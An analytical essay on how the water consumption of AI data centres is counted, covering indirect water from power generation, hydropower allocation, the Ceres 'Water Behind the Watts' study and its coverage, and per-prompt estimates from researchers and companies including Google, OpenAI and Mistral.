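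The objection that the water may come from another river basin is harder to answer. Alston and colleagues also modelled three data centres proposed for southeast Michigan, with a combined maximum demand of 4,625 megawatts. Indirect use made up 43% of the water consumed. The share of available water consumed rose most in eight river sub-basins, only two of which contained a data centre. In the other six, all the increase came from power stations. Someone worried about the town's wells would learn little from a total that includes water consumed in those six.

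The water used by power stations matters in the places where they are located. According to a Facilities Dive report on a study by the sustainability nonprofit Ceres, 66% of the electricity in seven states with about half of the country's data centres comes from plants that use water from areas with medium-high or worse water stress. It is sensible to report direct and indirect use separately and to name the basins where possible. Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard also treat the two as separate problems, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

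Double counting is easier to deal with. The utility may report the same litre as its own direct use, so adding its figure to the data centre's would count that litre twice. Carbon accounting has the same overlap, because one company's Scope 2 emissions are another's Scope 1. The overlap is harmless unless someone adds the two figures together. Alston and colleagues avoided the problem by adding only the change in each plant's consumption to government estimates that already included power stations.

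Data-centre operators can also fairly complain that hardly anyone else's water figures include the water used to generate their electricity. A home that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the American average, consumes about 130 litres (34 gallons) of water a day through its power supply at Berkeley's national intensity, none of which appears on its water bill. Comparing a data centre's direct and indirect consumption with what homes take from the tap is therefore unfair, and it also compares consumption with intake. This is a good reason to count the same things on both sides of a comparison, but not to ignore indirect water altogether, especially for an industry that uses so much electricity.

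### Average and marginal generation

Estimating the water used to generate a data centre's electricity requires deciding which power stations to count. Most studies use the grid's average water intensity, which is all the water its power stations consume divided by all the electricity they produce. The alternative is the marginal intensity, which counts only the plants that produce more because of the new demand.

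On the half-gas, half-wind grid in the example, the average is 0.59 litres per kilowatt-hour. But the wind farms already produce all they can, so gas plants would supply nearly all the extra electricity, at 1.17 litres. Using that rate doubles the estimate of the site's indirect consumption from 1.4 to 2.8 million litres. On some other grids the average is too high. Where half the power comes from nuclear plants that consume 3 litres per kilowatt-hour and half from gas, the average is about 2.1 litres, but the nuclear plants usually run near full output, so the extra electricity again comes from gas, at 1.17 litres.

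Researchers who study carbon emissions commonly use marginal rates to assess changes in demand, as Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid explain. Alston and colleagues did the same for water. They modelled the cheapest combination of Michigan's power plants for every hour of a year, first without the data centre and then with it, and attributed the difference to the data centre. Although the computers drew constant power, the water intensity of their electricity varied by about 50% between months. *ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of water use by supercomputers, also found that the water intensity of power generation can vary by more than 50% over time.

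The marginal method needs more assumptions. Alston and colleagues reduced Michigan's grid to four regions and kept the set of power plants fixed. Keeping the plants fixed is reasonable for a small load, but thousands of megawatts of new demand may lead a utility to build plants or delay closing old ones, and the water those plants use would then be part of the effect. The average is probably the better choice for a company's annual accounts, because all customers' shares add up to what the power stations consumed. Marginal intensity is the right concept for deciding whether to build a data centre in a particular place, though the estimate will be rougher.

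### What a wind or solar contract changes

As with carbon, analysts can estimate the water used to generate a data centre's electricity from the water intensity of the local grid (location-based accounting) or of the contracted power (market-based accounting). The Berkeley estimate is location-based, and so is *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which excludes "contractual procurement claims".

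The choice between counting by location and counting by contract changed Google's carbon rate nearly fourfold, and it can matter even more for water. Suppose the site on the coal grid signs a contract for 2.4 million kilowatt-hours of wind power, enough to match its yearly use. Counted by location, its indirect water consumption is still 5.3 million litres. Counted by contract, it falls to 24,000 litres (6,300 gallons), and the reported total drops from 8.3 million litres to 3.0 million. If the wind farm already existed and was selling its power to someone else, the contract has not reduced the water evaporated at coal plants.

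Some contracts do have an effect, because a developer may need a long-term buyer before a bank will finance a wind farm. Once built, the farm will displace some generation from fuel, but possibly in another state. A tonne of carbon dioxide has practically the same effect on the climate wherever a plant emits it, so a carbon saving in Texas can offset an emission in Virginia. Saving water in Texas, however, does not increase the supply in Virginia.

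ITIF is therefore right that contracts could change the Berkeley figure, but it would need to show which plants ran less as a result. A market-based figure shows only what kind of power a company paid for. Anyone concerned about a particular river also needs the location-based figure, and preferably the names of the plants.

### Power stations on the site

Some developers now plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from gas. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a former coal plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, that is to become a campus with up to 4.5 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity. They also list a project in Ohio with 9.2 gigawatts.

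How much water such a plant needs depends on its type. A simple gas turbine works like a jet engine and has no steam to condense, so Alston and colleagues set its water consumption at zero. Some of these turbines do use a little water, which they inject to reduce pollution or evaporate to cool the incoming air. A combined-cycle plant uses the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam and drive a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the same fuel, but it has to cool the steam.

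The amount of water an on-site gas plant consumes depends largely on how it is cooled. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite consumption of 0.49 to 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour for gas plants with cooling towers. At those rates, a 4.5-gigawatt plant running at full output would consume 53 to 205 million litres a day (14 to 54 million gallons). Dry cooling would cut this by more than 90%, according to ITIF, but the fans use 1 to 1.5% of the plant's output, compared with 0.5% for a wet tower, and the plant performs worse on hot days.

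Definitions differ on how to classify water used for on-site power generation. The Green Grid's original WUE counts water evaporated in on-site generation as direct use, while Masanet treats all water for generation as indirect, wherever the plant is. An analyst who adds the Green Grid's WUE to an indirect figure that applies the grid's water intensity to all the site's electricity will count on-site generation twice. An analyst who leaves the water for on-site generation out of both terms will miss it entirely. An on-site plant is likely to draw on the same local sources as the data centre, so the objection about distant basins does not apply to its water.

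### Water used to make the chips

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers repeatedly with very pure water, and water is also used in mining metals and making concrete and steel. Few researchers have estimated this embodied water, because this requires data from many suppliers in several countries. Only five of the 31 studies Masanet reviewed did so. The amount may be large. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a major operator whose supply chain accounts for over 99% of its corporate water footprint.

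In January 2026 Xylem, a company that sells water technology, and the research firm Global Water Intelligence published an analysis of AI's water demand. According to Xylem's *AI's Water Demand to Surge Nearly 130% by 2050* (2026), AI will add 30 trillion litres (7.9 trillion gallons) to the world's annual water demand by 2050. Power generation accounts for about 54% of the projected increase, chip manufacture for 42% and data centres for 4%.

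The 4% is the data centres' share of a projected increase in AI's water demand, not cooling's share of the water AI uses now. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering puts total demand in 2050 at more than 54 trillion litres and the growth in data centres' own demand at 272%. If those numbers are right, data centres make up about 2% of AI's water demand today and would make up 3% in 2050.

The analysis also measures withdrawals rather than consumption, as Nayar (2026) makes clear in *How Water Secures Reliability in the AI-Driven Energy Transition*. This makes power stations look much more important. At the American grid's average of 14 litres withdrawn for each litre consumed, the 16 trillion litres of withdrawals that power generation is expected to add would mean little more than 1 trillion litres of consumption. The data centres' own 4% is 1.2 trillion litres, most of which they would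 consume if they use cooling towers. The ratio may be quite different in other countries or in 2050, but the data centres' share of consumption would almost certainly be well above 4%.

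## Hydropower, and a headline about California's cities

Hydropower is the hardest source of electricity to include in a water estimate because analysts disagree about how much water it withdraws and consumes. Masanet found that many studies of data-centre water do not clearly state their assumptions about hydropower.

A hydroelectric plant consumes water through evaporation from the reservoir behind its dam, rather than by cooling steam. But many reservoirs also irrigate farms, supply cities, control floods and provide a place to sail and fish. To calculate consumption per kilowatt-hour, an analyst has to decide how much of the evaporation to attribute to the dam and what share of that to assign to electricity. To calculate withdrawal, they have to decide whether to count water that flows through a turbine and straight back into the river.

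### Evaporation, allocation and turbine flow

Suppose a reservoir covers 10 square kilometres and loses 1.5 metres of water a year to evaporation, while its power station generates 200 million kilowatt-hours a year. Gross evaporation is then 15 billion litres (4 billion gallons) a year, or 75 litres (20 gallons) per kilowatt-hour.

Before the dam, the valley also lost water to the air from its soil, plants and river. If that came to 0.9 metres a year, the dam has added only 0.6 metres. This net evaporation is 6 billion litres a year, or 30 litres per kilowatt-hour. Net evaporation better describes what the dam changed, but calculating it requires an estimate of what grew in a valley that may have been under water for 80 years.

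Researchers divide a reservoir's evaporation among its uses in several ways. Argonne National Laboratory uses a federal inventory of each dam's purposes, which range from irrigation and navigation to debris control, and allocates part of the water to electricity. Some researchers divide it by the economic value of each use, so hydropower's share rises when electricity becomes more valuable, even if nothing about the reservoir has changed. *Improved evaluation of the blue water footprint from hydropower* covers only 82 dams whose primary purpose is electricity. That avoids most of the problem of dividing the water, but these dams produce just 21% of the hydropower in the contiguous United States.

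Turbine flow is much larger than evaporation. A kilogram of water that falls 50 metres releases 9.81 × 50 = 491 joules, and a good turbine and generator turn about 90% of that into electricity. One kilowatt-hour therefore takes

3,600,000 ÷ (491 × 0.9) ≈ 8,200 litres (2,200 gallons).

A dam twice as high would need half as much water to generate the same amount of electricity. The table shows the results for the example reservoir, in litres per kilowatt-hour, first with all the evaporation attributed to electricity and then with a fifth of it.

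| Water counted | All assigned to electricity | One-fifth assigned to electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Gross evaporation | 75 | 15 |
| Net evaporation | 30 | 6 |
| Flow through the turbines | 8,200 | Not applicable |

The turbine flow is over 100 times the largest consumption figure and over 1,000 times the smallest. Most national withdrawal statistics exclude it because the water never leaves the river. Excluding it is reasonable for a dam with turbines at its foot, but less so for a plant that sends the river through a tunnel and leaves several kilometres of riverbed nearly dry.

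Real estimates of consumption vary about as widely as those in the example. In 2016 Emily Grubert, lead author on the terminology proposal discussed earlier, published estimates for American hydropower of 4.32 litres (1.1 gallons) and 84 litres (22 gallons) per kilowatt-hour, depending on how evaporation is counted. Hydropower consumes about twice as much water as coal at the lower value and 38 times as much at the higher.

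The Alliance for Water Efficiency still cites a 2003 National Renewable Energy Laboratory report that put water consumption at 18 gallons (68 litres) per kilowatt-hour for hydropower and 0.47 gallons (1.8 litres) for thermal power plants. The combined average was 2 gallons, about four times the thermal figure, although thermal plants generated 89% of the electricity. ITIF also uses 0.47 gallons for thermal plants, so its figure may be more than 20 years old.

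Hydropower's marginal water consumption is close to zero, whatever its average. Evaporation depends on the reservoir's area and the weather, and hardly at all on how much electricity the station generates. The river also limits how much the station can generate in a year. This is a good argument for leaving hydropower out when judging a proposed site, but a company still needs a rule for allocating the evaporation in its annual accounts.

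### What one assumption does to a national estimate

In *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi and Dominici estimated the water consumption of 472 large American data centres. They assumed that hydropower consumes 8.0 litres (2.1 gallons) per kilowatt-hour, about three times their figure for nuclear power, and estimated indirect consumption at 226 billion litres (60 billion gallons) a year. They explain in the supplement that the hydropower factor is contested because it depends on how evaporation is divided among a reservoir's purposes, so they repeated the calculation with hydropower at zero. This lowered indirect consumption by 43%, to 128 billion litres (34 billion gallons), which is still more than the 74 billion litres (20 billion gallons) they estimate for direct consumption.

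Publishing both results shows how much depends on this one choice, but setting hydropower's water use to zero gives only the lower end of the range. The difference between the two results implies that hydropower supplied about 12 of the data centres' 116 terawatt-hours. Their indirect water consumption would be about 181 billion litres (48 billion gallons) using Grubert's value of 4.32 litres per kilowatt-hour, and about 1,150 billion litres (304 billion gallons) using 84 litres, which is five times the main estimate.

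Excluding hydropower from the calculation also removes some western grid regions from the group with the most water-intensive electricity, while many eastern regions remain in it.

The figures for individual states need more caution because they seem to use a different factor. Indirect consumption in the 15 states with the most capacity adds up to 314 billion litres, more than the national total of 226 billion. For the part of the grid that the Grant County utility runs in Washington state, the figures imply 18 litres per kilowatt-hour, but no energy source on Guidi and Dominici's list exceeds 8.0. A hydropower factor of about 18 would explain both discrepancies. Oregon's indirect consumption of 132 billion litres, more than three times Virginia's, is therefore probably too high by their own stated assumptions.

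### From 3.4 trillion gallons to "consume"

The headline about California's cities goes back to *Water Behind the Watts*, which the nonprofit Ceres published on 25 August 2026. Ceres studied Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona, which together host about half of the country's data centres. It estimated that generating electricity for those data centres takes about 3.4 trillion gallons (12.9 trillion litres) of fresh water a year. Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* identifies this as withdrawal, but Ceres' own summary said that data centres "depend on" the water and described it as part of their "water use". Ceres also said the total was 12 times the combined annual water use of Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, D.C.

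Bloomberg Law covered the study the same day. Its headline, which the Water Education Foundation reproduced in a news digest, was "Data centers use more water than California cities, study says". The story's opening sentence was about electric power generation, but the headline left that out, so a reader could easily think that the data centres themselves took in the water. The headline also left out the seven states, so somebody who read nothing else might think the study was about data centres in California.

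Bloomberg Law also converted the total to 10.4 million acre-feet and compared it with the 8 million acre-feet (2.6 trillion gallons, or 9.9 trillion litres) that California's cities need in an average year, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The conversion is correct, but the comparison is uneven because cities need their water treated and piped to customers, while a power station can return most of what it withdraws to the river within minutes. The cities' figure also excludes the water used to generate their electricity.

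Two weeks later the technology site TechRadar covered the story in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026), whose summary line was "Data centers in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water". The number was the same, but "consume" implied that data centres had used up the water, when power stations had returned most of it.

Mark (2026), in a blog post that repeats the headline and links to the story on Yahoo, warns that the figure "might be a bit overstated" because it counts withdrawals, including hydropower water that returns to the river immediately. As a measure of consumption, the figure is far too high. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that all the country's data centres indirectly consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023, a sixteenth as much. If half of that belongs to the seven states, their share is about 0.32 million acre-feet.

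The ranking in the headline would then probably reverse. If California's cities consume 12% of their supply, as people and businesses do across the contiguous United States, they consume about 0.96 million acre-feet, three times the data centres' share. The true percentage is likely to be higher, because California is dry and people there water their lawns.

Other coverage contains similar slips. ESG Dive reported that the data centres' indirect water use could increase *by* between 4.1 and 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030, whereas Ceres, according to the energy news site Latitude Media, projected that it could rise *to* between 4 and 8 trillion. Trellis cites a separate forecast, from Bluefield Research, that power generation will account for over 70% of data centres' water consumption by 2030, but the line under its headline gives this as a share of withdrawals.

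### What the total probably includes

Ceres began with federal data on how much electricity each power plant generated and whether it used fresh water. It identified more than 1,400 plants in the seven states, but only 194 reported their water use, and nobody had independently verified those reports. For the others, Latitude Media reports, Ceres used the World Resources Institute's standard water-use factors for each type of generation. It then assigned data centres part of each state's water in proportion to their share of the state's electricity use.

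Ceres acknowledges that this last step is weak because electricity crosses state lines. Kirsten James, who directs its water programme, told Latitude Media that the analysis was not a precise science but gave at least a sense of the scale.

California had the highest total of the seven states, at almost 1.4 trillion gallons (5.3 trillion litres). Trellis and ESG Dive attribute this to the state's dependence on hydropower, and ESG Dive cites the study for this explanation. In Ohio, Georgia and Virginia, thermal plants accounted for more than 90% of the water.

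It is less clear what Ceres counted as hydropower's water. Ceres did not specify in its summary whether it included water that passes through turbines. Mark writes that the figure includes water returned to the river, while ESG Dive mentions the large volumes that reservoirs can lose to evaporation.

The size of the number supports Mark's account. Even if hydropower evaporated 84 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would take 63 terawatt-hours to evaporate 5.3 trillion litres. That is a third of all the electricity American data centres used in 2024, and data centres in California cannot plausibly have used that much hydropower. If turbine flow counts, 1.3 terawatt-hours from dams 100 metres high would be enough. Ceres probably included some turbine flow, but this is an inference from one state's total, and an error in the factors could also produce a large number.

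Counting turbine flow would also make the total hard to interpret, because the same litre would count again at every dam on the river. Building another dam would increase the water that data centres "use", even if no more water evaporated and every city downstream received as much as before.

### Why the Berkeley estimate can also be right

Ceres's total is 16 times Berkeley's, although it covers only about half as many data centres. The two figures are compatible because Ceres estimated withdrawal in 2024, while Berkeley estimated consumption in 2023. Berkeley therefore counted the water that evaporates from reservoirs but not the water that passes through the turbines.

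Much of the gap comes from once-through cooling. American data centres used about 192 terawatt-hours in 2024. If half of that was used in the seven states, the national average of 43.8 litres withdrawn per kilowatt-hour, which excludes turbine flow, gives about 1.1 trillion gallons (4.2 trillion litres). Adding California's 1.4 trillion gallons brings the total to 2.5 trillion.

The remaining 0.9 trillion gallons could have several causes. The seven states may account for more than half of data centres' electricity, and some of them, such as Illinois with its nuclear stations, rely on plants that withdraw more water than average. Or the standard factors may be too high for some of the plants that did not report. The Berkeley estimate cannot show which explanation is right, because power stations with very different withdrawals can consume similar amounts of water.

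### Withdrawal as a measure of drought risk

Ceres works with investors, who want to know whether a drought could interrupt the electricity supply or make electricity more expensive. Consumption is a poor guide to that risk, especially for power stations with once-through cooling. James argues that even where data centres' use is relatively small, planners need to know how any additional withdrawal would affect the basin.

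Hydropower depends on flowing water more than any other source of electricity does. Lakes Mead and Powell, reservoirs on the Colorado River, have fallen to unprecedented lows that threaten their power stations' output, according to Canary Media's *America's hydropower challenge goes beyond the West*. An estimate of water use based only on evaporation would miss this danger and might show an improvement, because a shrinking lake has less surface for water to evaporate from.

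That is a reason to look at withdrawal, but total withdrawal doesn't measure risk. A dam 50 metres high needs twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as one 100 metres high, but either station loses about half its output if its river's flow halves. A large hydroelectric plant on a reliable river can add trillions of litres to the total and face little risk, while a gas plant with cooling towers in Arizona adds very little and may face much more.

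Ceres's findings on the location of power stations are more relevant to drought. Maven's Notebook, a California water news site, reproduced a summary in which 66% of the power plants that use water were in areas with medium-high to extremely high water stress. This figure also changed in the coverage, with ESG Dive and Facilities Dive both reporting it as 66% of the electricity. The two shares can be quite different, because a small gas plant counts as much as a large nuclear station in a tally of plants.

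## Water per prompt

The most familiar figure for AI's water use is a bottle of water per prompt. It grew out of an estimate, about 30 times smaller, for an older OpenAI model, GPT-3. The researcher who made that estimate no longer applies it to current systems.

### From a bottle for 30 answers to a bottle for one

In work first released in 2023, Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 consumes 500 millilitres of water (0.13 gallons) for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses. They modelled this figure rather than measuring it, and it includes the water used to generate the electricity.

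They started from a statement by GPT-3's developers that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or 0.004 per page. They assumed the same for a request with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. For Microsoft's American data centres they used an average WUE of 0.55 and a PUE of 1.17, and for the grid an average of 3.14 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour. One response then consumes

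0.004 × 0.55 + 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.14 = 0.0022 + 0.0147 = 0.0169 litres.

That is about 17 millilitres (0.004 gallons), so a bottle lasts for about 30 responses. Power stations account for 87% of the water.

The range of 10 to 50 reflects the location of the computers rather than the length of the answers. The same response consumes 7 millilitres of water in Ireland and 48 in Washington state. *How much water does AI consume?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, gives this spread as 1.8 to 12 litres per kilowatt-hour. Washington's figure is so high because most of its electricity is hydropower. Masley calculates in *I might have found the specific way* that excluding evaporation from reservoirs would cut Washington's figure to about 5.5 millilitres.

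In September 2024 the Washington Post applied the method to a newer model, GPT-4. For *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, Verma and Tan worked with Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, and estimated that ChatGPT uses 519 millilitres (0.14 gallons) of water to write a 100-word email, as Crouse (2024) reports in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*. According to Tom's Hardware, the figure varies by state, from 235 millilitres in Texas to 1,408 in Washington.

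All three numbers are about 30 times the GPT-3 values for the same places. The assumptions about cooling and the grid had therefore hardly changed, and nearly all the increase came from assuming higher energy use. According to Masley, the Post assumed 140 watt-hours for an email, compared with 4 for a GPT-3 response.

That is implausibly high. As Masley points out, the servers drew about 10 kilowatts, so one short email would have had to occupy a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice a server answers many prompts at once.

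Masley suspects that Ren reached the bottle figure by scaling up measurements of a smaller model, Llama-3-70B, in proportion to size. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about 26 times as many as Llama-3-70B. But it reportedly uses only about 280 billion of them for each token, and the measurements of the smaller model came from a test system much less efficient than a commercial service. Masley concludes that the bottle figure was 50 to 250 times too high.

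This reconstruction is a guess, and it does not quite match Ren's own account. According to Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, Ren took the energy estimate from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a public calculator. EcoLogits also models energy instead of measuring it, so it could have introduced a similar error.

Ren told Sentient that the GPT-4 estimate was the best possible at the time but "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". Masley went further than this in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), suggesting that Ren no longer agrees with the statistic at all. EcoLogits now estimates 6.11 millilitres (0.002 gallons) for an email written with ChatGPT, about 1/85 of the Post's figure. Ren attributes the change to new methods and data, and considers it broadly consistent with the efficiency gains Google has reported.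 Both bottle figures are now out of date, though Masley found Newsweek still repeating the larger one in February 2026.

### The companies' figures

In a June 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours of energy and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain what "average" meant or which water the figure counted. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed having a real number but noted that plenty was missing.

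Dividing 0.32 millilitres by 0.34 watt-hours gives 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for cooling alone. Generating the electricity would consume about three times as much water at the American average, so the 0.32-millilitre figure probably leaves out indirect water.

Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres, published that July, and Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres, published in August, are much better documented. Mistral AI says that a model ten times bigger has roughly ten times the impact for the same number of tokens, so its figure applies only to the model it studied, Mistral Large 2. The company also had to approximate the impact of manufacturing the chips, because nobody has compiled a reliable inventory of what goes into them.

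Newer figures from companies are scarce. Google published an environmental report in 2026, but its sustainability website still cites the analysis of the median prompt from May 2025. For agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, the best evidence comes from users who logged their own work. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives a median of about 0.6 kilowatt-hours for a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

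| Model or service | Task | Figure | Boundary | Median or mean | Measured or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Li and colleagues) | 150–300 words of output | 17 mL | Direct and indirect | Neither: one assumed request | Modelled |
| GPT-4 (Verma and Tan) | 100-word email | 519 mL | Direct and indirect | Neither: one assumed request | Modelled |
| ChatGPT (Altman) | "Average query" | 0.32 mL | Not stated, probably direct | "Average", undefined | Not stated |
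| Gemini (Elsworth and colleagues) | Text prompt | 0.26 mL | Direct | Median | Electricity measured, water calculated |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | 400-token response | 45 mL | Direct, indirect and embodied | Neither: fixed length | Modelled |
| ChatGPT, 2026 (EcoLogits, in Sentient) | One email | 6.11 mL | Not stated | Neither: one assumed request | Modelled |
| Claude Code (Skeptical Science) | One session | 0.6 kWh of electricity | Electricity only | Median | Tokens logged, energy modelled |

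### Adding the power station's water to Google's figure

Google's figure is the easiest to extend because the company also published the energy. The median prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, and that already includes the building's overhead, so there is no need to multiply by PUE. At Berkeley's average of 4.52 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, generating the electricity consumes

0.00024 × 4.52 = 0.00108 litres,

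or 1.08 millilitres. The total rises from 0.26 to 1.34 millilitres (0.0004 gallons), about five times as much. The table repeats the calculation with other water intensities.

| Water counted | Litres per kWh of electricity | Indirect (mL) | Total (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct consumption only | – | – | 0.26 |
| With consumption at thermal power plants (ITIF) | 1.8 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| With average US consumption (Li and colleagues) | 3.14 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
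| With average consumption for US data centres (Berkeley) | 4.52 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Withdrawal, without flow through hydropower turbines | 43.8 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Withdrawal, with hydropower | 386 | 92.7 | 93.0 |

The last two rows use withdrawal for the data centre as well, at 0.33 millilitres. The final intensity comes from the World Resources Institute, and Li and colleagues mention it only to explain why they chose the lower one. A critic could therefore claim 93 millilitres for the same prompt that Google puts at 0.26. The consumption figures alone range from 0.26 to 1.34 millilitres.

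These totals are approximate because Google also has data centres outside the United States and has contracts for clean power.

### The dispute over Google's comparison

Elsworth and colleagues described Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 millilitres, from Mistral, and 50, the top of Li and colleagues' range. In *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Calma's article in The Verge, Ren said Google was "hiding the critical information". Google had compared its direct water use with his estimate of direct and indirect use combined. Ren also criticised the company for not publishing the length of the median prompt. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the energy use of data centres, said Google's number showed only the tip of the iceberg.

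Google's paper defines water consumption per prompt as water for cooling the data centre. It uses consumption because evaporated water is no longer available locally. Google argues that its measurements are more accurate than outsiders' models. It declined to answer most of Calma's questions on the record.

In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley accepts that the comparison was unfair and adds that Google cited the top of Li and colleagues' range, although their American average was 16.9 millilitres. But Masley does not think publishing a clearly labelled direct figure is deceptive, and faults The Verge for never telling readers how much water that figure left out. Masley's own total of 1.62 millilitres is slightly higher than the 1.34 above because Masley rounds 0.24 watt-hours up to 0.3.

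Both criticisms seem fair. Counting only direct water, Google's median prompt consumes about an eighth as much as Li and colleagues' average response (0.26 millilitres against 2.2). If indirect water is added to both at 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, it consumes about a seventeenth as much (1.01 millilitres against 16.9). Google's figure is therefore lower by roughly one order of magnitude, rather than the more than two its comparison implied. This estimate is still imprecise, because nobody outside Google knows whether its median answer is as long as the one Li and colleagues assumed.

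Much of the remaining gap may be due to the age of the estimates. Google reports that the median prompt's energy use fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. That implies the median prompt in May 2024 used about 7.9 watt-hours of energy and directly consumed about 8.6 millilitres of water. Adding indirect water gives a total of 33 to 44 millilitres, depending on which of the two American averages one uses. That is below the 45 to 50 millilitres that Google dismissed, but well inside Li and colleagues' full range of 10 to 50 per response. A per-prompt figure more than a year old is probably a poor guide to the current service.

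### What the median leaves out

Google's published median is the average for one of the models that serve Gemini, not strictly the median of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models by that average, and used the model that handles the prompt in the middle.

Suppose a company has three models and receives 100 prompts. A small model answers 70 of them at an average of 0.2 watt-hours, a medium one answers 25 at 1 watt-hour, and a large one answers 5 at 20 watt-hours. The middle prompt goes to the small model, so the published median is 0.2. The mean is

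(70 × 0.2 + 25 × 1 + 5 × 20) ÷ 100 = 1.39 watt-hours,

seven times as high. If five more users switch from the small model to the large one, total energy rises by 71% and the median stays at 0.2. The company could also lower its median sharply by making a smaller model the default, even if none of its models became more efficient.

The median describes a typical prompt well, but calculating total water use requires the mean and the number of prompts, and Google has published neither for Gemini. Readers can easily miss the difference between a median and a mean. In the MIT Technology Review article *In a first, Google has released data*, Crownhart (2025) called the energy figure a median but the water figure an average, although Google calculated the water figure from the median energy.

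### Long answers, video and agents

A prompt's water use depends heavily on how much text the model produces. An early estimate by de Vries put a ChatGPT query at about 3 watt-hours, ten times what Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in 2025. Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to length, because the older estimate assumed 2,000 tokens of output, or about 1,500 words. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can easily produce more than that. If energy per token stays the same, adding 8,000 tokens of working to a 400-token answer makes its energy and water use 21 times as high.

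Google's figure also covers only text prompts. Prompts that ask Gemini to generate images or video, or to analyse a lot of data, use considerably more energy, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI's power drain* (2025). Google's paper has no water figure for them.

With agents the difference is far larger. Someone may give a coding agent one instruction and leave it for hours to read files, write code, run tests and start again when they fail. At each step, the model processes its instructions and earlier results again. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) describes a Claude Code session as hundreds of queries, each longer than the median query. Couch therefore estimated the energy for each kind of token and multiplied it by the number of those tokens in real sessions.

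Skeptical Science used the same approach. Its median of 0.6 kilowatt-hours has a range of 0.25 to 1.2, mainly because the author had to guess how much energy the model uses to reread text it has already processed. Average daily use was 3.0 kilowatt-hours. Fast Company Middle East describes what appears to be the same project, in which Zeke Hausfather logged 1,138 prompts to Claude Code over eight weeks in the summer of 2026. Hausfather suspected that the figures from Google and OpenAI no longer reflected how people use AI.

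If the median session consumed water at the same rate as Google's prompt, 5.6 litres per kilowatt-hour including indirect water, it would consume about 3.4 litres (0.9 gallons), with a range of 1.4 to 6.7 litres. That is as much water as 2,500 median Gemini prompts consume, or nearly seven of the half-litre bottles. About four-fifths of it would evaporate at power stations and reservoirs. The estimate is rough because it is based on one person's work and another company's cooling data. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for the median text prompt to be a useful guide to an agent's session.

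### Dividing training among the answers

None of this includes the water used to train the model. Li and colleagues started from a 2021 estimate by David Patterson and others that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity. They calculated that, at the average rate for Microsoft's American data centres, training would consume about 700,000 litres (185,000 gallons) of water on site. Adding the water used to generate the electricity brings the total to 5.4 million litres (1.4 million gallons).

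The location of the training is not public. At the rates for Microsoft's various sites, the total would range from 2.3 million litres in Ireland to 15.3 million in Washington state. Some of these sites were still under construction in 2023, three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, so the range shows how much the total depends on location but not where the water was used.

The training water per answer is the water used to train the model divided by the number of answers it gives before the company retires it. If GPT-3 gave 100 million answers, training adds 54 millilitres to each, three times the water for the answer itself. If it gave 10 billion, training adds about half a millilitre. Nobody can know the total number of answers while the model is still in use, and companies rarely publish it afterwards.

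Mistral reports that Large 2 had consumed 281 million litres of water (74 million gallons) after 18 months of use. TechSpot reports that 91% of this came from developing and using the model, but a reader would need separate figures for development and use. Suppose the model had given a billion 400-token answers by then. At the published figure of 45 millilitres each, those answers would account for 45 million litres. Training and everything else would account for the other 236 million, or 236 millilitres per answer, about five times the published figure.

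Whether to include training depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to send one more prompt can reasonably ignore it, because the training has already happened. But companies train models because they expect people to use them, so users as a group bear some responsibility for that training and for the training of the next model. Epoch AI takes the second view. Its newer estimate of about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message includes a share of the energy used for development. Mistral proposes that companies publish separate figures for the impact of training and the impact of one answer. This is better, because readers can combine the two using any assumption about the number of answers.

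### Whether a person's own use matters

A per-prompt figure is most useful to someone wondering whether to feel guilty about using a chatbot. Masley puts the average American's water consumption at 1,600 litres (423 gallons) a day, including the water behind food and electricity. A person would have to send about 12,000 text prompts a day, at 1.34 millilitres each, to add 1% to that. Epoch AI similarly finds that a household would have to send over 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use.

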